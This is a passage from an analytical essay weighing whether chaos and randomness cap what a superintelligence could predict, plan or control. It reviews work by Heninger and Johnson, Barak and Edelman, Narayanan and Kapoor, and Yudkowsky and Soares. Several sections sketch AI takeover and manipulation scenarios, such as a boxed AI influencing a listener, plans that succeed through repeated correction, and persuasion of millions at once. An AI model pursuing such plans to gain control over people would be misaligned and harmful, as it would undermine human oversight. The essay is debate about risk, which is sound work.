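2. An intelligence that kept growing would have to keep improving its predictions.
3. Beyond a certain level of detail the universe is random and chaotic, so predictions can't keep improving.
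4. Therefore no intelligence can keep growing, and there is no risk of a runaway AI.

Steps 1 to 3 show at most that ability has a ceiling. People would be safe only if their own ability were already close to that ceiling, and none of the steps is about how close it is. In the idealised game of pinball, for example, even a very careful player's forecasts would fall far short of the quantum limit.

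Step 2 is also doubtful, because many problems involve hardly any chance. Quantum randomness doesn't hinder someone proving a theorem or looking for a mistake in a program. Even where chance matters a great deal, a better player has an advantage. No one can predict the dice in backgammon, yet programs have played it about as well as the best people since the 1990s. If a program has a 55 per cent chance of winning each game against a human champion, it has about a 99.9 per cent chance of being ahead after 1,000 games.

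Vallati gives the example of an AI that could not outsmart people by planning around extremely accurate long-term weather forecasts, because forecasts have a limited range. That is correct, but it rules out only plans that need such forecasts. A general, for example, can still prepare for rain without knowing next month's weather.

### Hidden variables

The opposite argument in The Conversation begins with Einstein's view that quantum theory is incomplete:

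1. The universe may look random only because human reasoning is too limited, and hidden variables may determine what happens.
2. In that case the universe is deterministic, and therefore fully predictable.
3. A superintelligence could discover the hidden variables.
4. It could then predict the future, and randomness would no longer limit its growth.

The first step could be true, because the Bell tests don't exclude every kind of hidden variable. The second step, inferring predictability from determinism, is a mistake, and Bohmian mechanics is a counterexample.

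The third step is ambiguous, because discovering a hidden variable could mean finding out that it exists and what law it follows, or measuring its value in a particular case. Bohmian mechanics supplies the law but has not improved any forecasts, because the values remain inaccessible. Even a machine that obtained them would face the other limits on a predictor inside the world.

Both arguments assume that the power of an AI depends on whether the universe is really random. If physicists found out tomorrow that Bohmian mechanics is true and that the world is in quantum equilibrium, every measurable probability would stay the same, so a machine could do exactly what it can do today.

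Vallati concluded by recommending caution, because people know too little about both the universe and AI. He also thought a runaway AI implausible on practical grounds, because AI systems in 2019 each did one well-defined job, such as playing chess, but that reason is now out of date.

### Chaos and small advantages

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting the future and planning, the two abilities it treats as intelligence. Many natural and social systems are chaotic, so even vastly better data would extend predictions only a little further ahead. Vastly more computing power would improve plans only a little, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. This argument would apply even in a deterministic universe.

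The paper tested the part about plans with the chess program Stockfish, which played against itself to produce 100 middlegame positions. In each one, Stockfish chose a move after examining a limited number of possible continuations. The paper compared these choices with the three best moves from a search of 17 billion (2³⁴) positions, which took about four hours. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the search changed the chosen move only about 5 per cent of the time. A search of about 1 billion (2³⁰) positions was no more likely to find one of the best moves than a search of about 8 million (2²³).

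These are diminishing returns, but they begin well above the human level. A program that examines 17 billion positions in four hours examines half a million in less than half a second, and a modern chess program with half a second per move beats any person. The experiment compares superhuman players with slightly stronger ones, so it can't show that people are close to the best possible play.

Small improvements also add up. A player with a 5 per cent chance of finding a better move on each turn will find at least one in 87 per cent of 40-move games. The paper itself estimates that such a player would win 60 to 70 per cent of the time if they never chose a worse move. It adds that a machine that can predict share prices five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading, and that clients will prefer an accountant who finds 3 per cent more in tax savings. In a competition, a marginal advantage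 can take most of the winnings, so the paper's conclusion is much less reassuring than it sounds.

The part about chaos has a different weakness, which is that people can control some chaotic systems without being able to forecast them for long. Experimenters have used small corrections to control examples of two systems on the paper's list, double pendulums and irregular heartbeats.

The argument also proves too much, because its premises apply to people as well as machines. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that squirrels are subject to chaos too, yet people plan far better than squirrels do. The conclusion follows only if people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth using.

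In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala examined earlier versions of the argument and found no support for that premise. He accepts that prediction has real limits, but points out that people may be far from them. He also cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while others such as stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts performed badly. Much of the difference came from feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, so they become skilled at predicting a chaotic system within its horizon. Parole officers may do badly because there is a real limit on predicting people, or only because they lack useful practice. A machine that could learn from millions of cases might do better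 if the problem is lack of practice, but it could not overcome a real limit.

### Skills with low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson draw a narrower conclusion from chaos. They consider a machine with as much intelligence and computing power as physics allows, and ask how much "headroom" it would have above people. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because most people can already force a draw, while chess has plenty. It argues that pinball has a low ceiling for everyone, because no player can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks still have ample headroom, so their argument allows for a machine that outperforms people overall.

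Pinball is a poor example of a game where chaos sets a low limit on performance. Chaos limits how well anyone can predict the path of a ball that nobody touches, which is different from limiting how many points a player can score. AI Impacts says that a machine could beat people only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. Both are ways of playing better, and expert players already steer the ball towards places where they can control it.

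The argument works better against stories like one AI Impacts tells, in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for people to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because a chaotic system somewhere in the chain would make the next event unpredictable. This is a good objection to any plan that has to succeed from a single initial action.

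A plan that allows for corrections is much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of which works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If one failure ruins the plan, it succeeds only 12 per cent of the time. If the planner can notice a failure and retry that step once, the plan succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The planner doesn't need to predict which steps will fail, but it must keep watching and acting, which an AI confined to one conversation could not do.

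Readers of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that how far an AI could surpass humans is a separate question from whether it could be omniscient. One imagined a machine that could imitate ten trillion unusually capable people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal and with robots to command. Such a machine would be no better than anyone else at forecasting the weather a year ahead, but it would outperform humanity at most kinds of work. Another comment was that anyone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

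Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain might make it harder for a machine to gain precise, long-term control over a person. AI Impacts describes one method that would fail, in which the machine simulates the person, tries many messages on the simulation, and sends the one that worked best. This method is unreliable if even an exact copy of a brain stops matching the original within about a second.

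But persuaders have never needed to simulate a brain. Fraudsters and advertisers exploit weaknesses that many people share, and they can test a message on a thousand real people instead of simulating one. AI Impacts thinks the limit on manipulation might still be fairly low. It proposed checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that people are so easy to manipulate that no such limit would protect them. Another was slightly reassured, reasoning that if chaos in the mind makes influence wear off, a retreat in the countryside would be enough to clear it. The 2026 persuasion experiments give this some support, since most of the effect of a single conversation faded.

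### Long-term plans

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of scientific research. They doubt that it would take control, because its opponents would have AI too. Their argument, which they offer as more likely than not and not as a proof, runs roughly as follows:

1. The further ahead people plan, the less extra intelligence helps, because beyond some point even the best forecast is no better than a simple rule.
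2. AI will therefore have its greatest advantage in short tasks whose results people can check, such as writing software or designing a bridge.
3. People can use AI for such tasks without giving it any long-term goals.
4. So an AI with long-term goals of its own would have no decisive advantage over people with these tools.

Barak and Edelman imagine two rival companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain how a decision would raise sales, and the human executive can check whether it did. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could understand until it succeeded years later, like a queen sacrifice in chess. They think such strategies would rarely work outside games, because too many unpredictable things would happen in the meantime.

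Barak and Edelman draw some of their evidence from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men, scored on a scale with an average of 5. Those who became doctors had scored 7.4 on average and economists 7.0, compared with 6.4 for members of parliament and 6.7 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees. Yet these executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons.

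AI Impacts replies that the scores would look the same if companies also wanted other qualities, such as charisma, and had to accept somewhat lower scores to get them. The average score also rose with company size, which suggests the opposite conclusion. It was 5.8 for executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 for medium-sized companies and 6.7 for the largest, where decisions usually affect more people for longer. In any case, differences between people are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

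The first premise is reasonable for forecasts, but an advantage can build up over many years even if nobody can see that far ahead. Suppose two companies start out the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 5 per cent because the first makes slightly better products. After 20 years the first is two and a half times as large as the second, though its managers never had to foresee the twentieth year.

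Barak and Edelman could answer that people with AI tools would improve their products just as quickly. This depends on whether a person who stays in charge adds anything, and in chess that seems doubtful now. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat programs that played alone. They know of no major tournament of that kind since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and presume that the human partner would now be superfluous. People may remain useful for longer in running a company, which, unlike chess, involves work such as winning employees' trust and deciding what the company is for. AI Impacts nevertheless thinks that people with narrow AI tools would probably lose to a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

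### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They argue that people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge, and that AI is one more tool. They expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real tasks, mainly those that require great speed. In many others, they think much of the error is "irreducible" because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit.

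As examples, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response to their essay, describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. Given their wording, neither has clearly failed so far, but both look weaker than they did in 2025.

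AI systems tied with professional forecasters in the summer of 2026, which is consistent with the prediction. But the AI systems had been far behind a year earlier, and nothing in their rapid improvement suggests that they have reached a limit. Their success in the 2026 Metaculus Cup is evidence against the general idea behind the prediction more than against its exact wording, because the contest was not restricted to geopolitics and did not match AI against a trained team. A clear AI lead on questions such as elections would refute the prediction.

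AI systems changed people's views more than elite debaters did and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to counting donations as evidence of an AI's persuasive power. In discussing an earlier test, in which an AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often give to charity of their own accord. Such tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

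The results do weaken a supporting part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but the AI systems' lead over the debaters seems to have come from writing much more, much faster. They had admitted they didn't know how much allowance to make for people's limited patience. Outside an experiment, nobody is likely to make any. An AI no more persuasive than a skilled fraudster could do far more harm by talking to a million people at once.

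By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, based their case on different grounds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects will be limited less by its abilities than by how fast people and organisations change. Even if AI discovers drugs faster, for instance, patients must still wait through years of clinical trials. They treat this as a reason to ask how trials could become faster, not as proof that little will change.

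Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, AI agents wrote papers on AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. They take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously and plan to repeat the tests with better models. They mainly recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to withstand harm from AI even when efforts to make the models safe have failed. Their argument is about how quickly ability turns into power and doesn't require a fixed limit on how well a machine can forecast or persuade, so it is harder to refute with the result of a forecasting or persuasion contest.

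### Speed, numbers and better science

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think such a machine could do far more than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but don't argue that it could predict everything. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies the book, they accept that physics sets limits but argue that human brains are far from them. Physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and can copy themselves and share what they learn. They think a large advantage in just one or two respects might be decisive.

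Their figure for speed comes from a simple calculation. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one firing, a machine could think

10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times as fast as a person. In one day it could do 27 years' worth of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain in detail.

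Extra speed would do little to extend a weather forecast, because its range depends on the data and how fast errors grow. Speed would help much more with control, because a controller that responds sooner doesn't have to predict as far ahead. The writer Gwern, in a passage quoted by a reader of Understanding AI, gives the example of experimental fusion reactors. The hot gas inside them is extremely chaotic, and the control systems contain it by being very fast rather than very clever.

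Much of the world wouldn't speed up to match a machine that thinks faster. If thinking took up nine tenths of a research project and waiting for experiments the other tenth, a machine that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the project only about ten times sooner. It could gain more by running many experiments at once, or by replacing some of them with simulations, though simulations would help only where its theories were already good enough to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of speed is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on bottlenecks. They disagree about how many of the delays a machine could get around.

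Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated much larger societies without any difference in brain size, as a precedent for small advantages deciding a conflict. The comparison is less useful for measuring what intelligence alone can achieve, because smallpox killed enormous numbers of people and tens of thousands of local allies fought on the Spanish side. But it does show that one group can come to control another without predicting its behaviour in detail. A chess program wins in a similar way, by having a good answer to whichever move its opponent makes.

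Some of Yudkowsky's claims depend on inferring a great deal from very little data. In 2008 he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, at least as a hypothesis worth considering. A machine that knew enough mathematics might well think of it. But near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the apple's motion differ by only about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam could detect. To find out which theory was right, the machine would need better instruments or other observations, just as human physicists did.
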